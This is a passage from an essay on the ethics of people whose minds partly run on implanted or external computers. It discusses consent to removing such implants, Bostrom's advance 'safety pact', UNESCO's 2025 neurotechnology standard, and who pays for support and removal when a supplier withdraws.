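A hybrid may feel content while their family or doctors believe that something important has been lost. The hybrid's contentment proves little, but relatives can also be wrong, or may just miss the person they knew. A New Yorker profile describes a woman who became so impulsive after receiving an implant that her family said they grieved for her old self. Their grief was good evidence that she had changed, but it couldn't by itself show that she was worse off.

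The same profile describes a woman who became suicidal and felt detached from herself during a trial of brain stimulation for depression. Her doctors wanted to remove the implant, but she thought it hadn't had enough time to work. They told her she was not competent to decide. Frederic Gilbert, the philosopher who had interviewed Leggett, found the woman's long emails coherent and rational, and thought removing the device against her wishes might violate her rights.

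In *How I became myself after merging with a computer*, Gilbert, Ienca and Cook (2023) ask whether a merger like Leggett's raises human rights issues. Vooijs and colleagues describe them as arguing that the person after implantation may be a new, "symbiotic" person who needs to consent separately to removal. Ienca has compared removal without consent to taking someone's organ, though he makes an exception for medical necessity. It is unclear whether that exception would cover a suspected loss of experience that no medical test could confirm.

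Bostrom suggests giving authority to the earlier person instead. Someone planning to modify their mind would make what he calls a safety pact, authorizing people they trust to undo the changes if those people concluded that the earlier self would not have approved. An upload could appoint an unmodified copy of itself as overseer, with a limited time to act.

The two proposals conflict. If the hybrid is a new person whose consent is essential, a pact signed before the first operation can't justify removing their hardware. If the pact does bind them, a contented hybrid could lose years of memories because an earlier self was too cautious. Leggett could hardly have known in advance how much she would come to value her device.

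An advance agreement to pause the transition seems easier to defend than one to reverse it. The person could agree that if named relatives and independent doctors both reported a loss, the share of their mind running on external computers would stop growing until tests were complete. The hybrid would keep everything they already had, and could take part in the tests and argue their case. Full reversal against their wishes would need much stronger evidence, such as a serious functional loss that they were demonstrably unable to recognise. They could still lose work during a pause, so the agreement should also specify who would compensate them.

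### Rules on removal and continued support

UNESCO's member states adopted the first global standard on the ethics of neurotechnology in Samarkand in November 2025 (Smedley, 2025). Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* describes the standard as covering a product's whole life, from design to disposal, and addressing companies and research organisations as well as governments. It is not legally binding, and a UNESCO brochure presents it as a framework to help countries write their own regulations. A patient whose supplier closes therefore needs national law, a contract or a willing hospital to obtain repairs or safe removal.

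The right to refuse surgery gives only partial protection. Tubig and Gilbert point out that doctors need a patient's cooperation to remove an implant, but that a company can make it useless by withdrawing support. Ownership is also unsettled. *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* raises the question of whether manufacturers should keep property rights over devices, and the AI that runs them, once these are part of someone's body.

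Researchers also disagree about what they owe people when a trial ends. Vooijs and colleagues found that some argue anyone who benefits should keep access, while others warn that lifelong support could make trials too expensive to run. Insurers generally don't pay for experimental implants, so a participant who wants one removed may have to cover the cost. In one study, removing a deep brain stimulator cost an average of $12,729.

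Regulators could require companies to set aside money for support and removal before the first operation, and to deposit their designs and software where another firm could use them. Tubig and Gilbert note that any hospital with a cardiology service can look after a heart pacemaker, while only a few specialised centres can look after experimental brain implants. Besides spare parts, a hybrid would need somebody to keep running the particular computer that held part of their mind.
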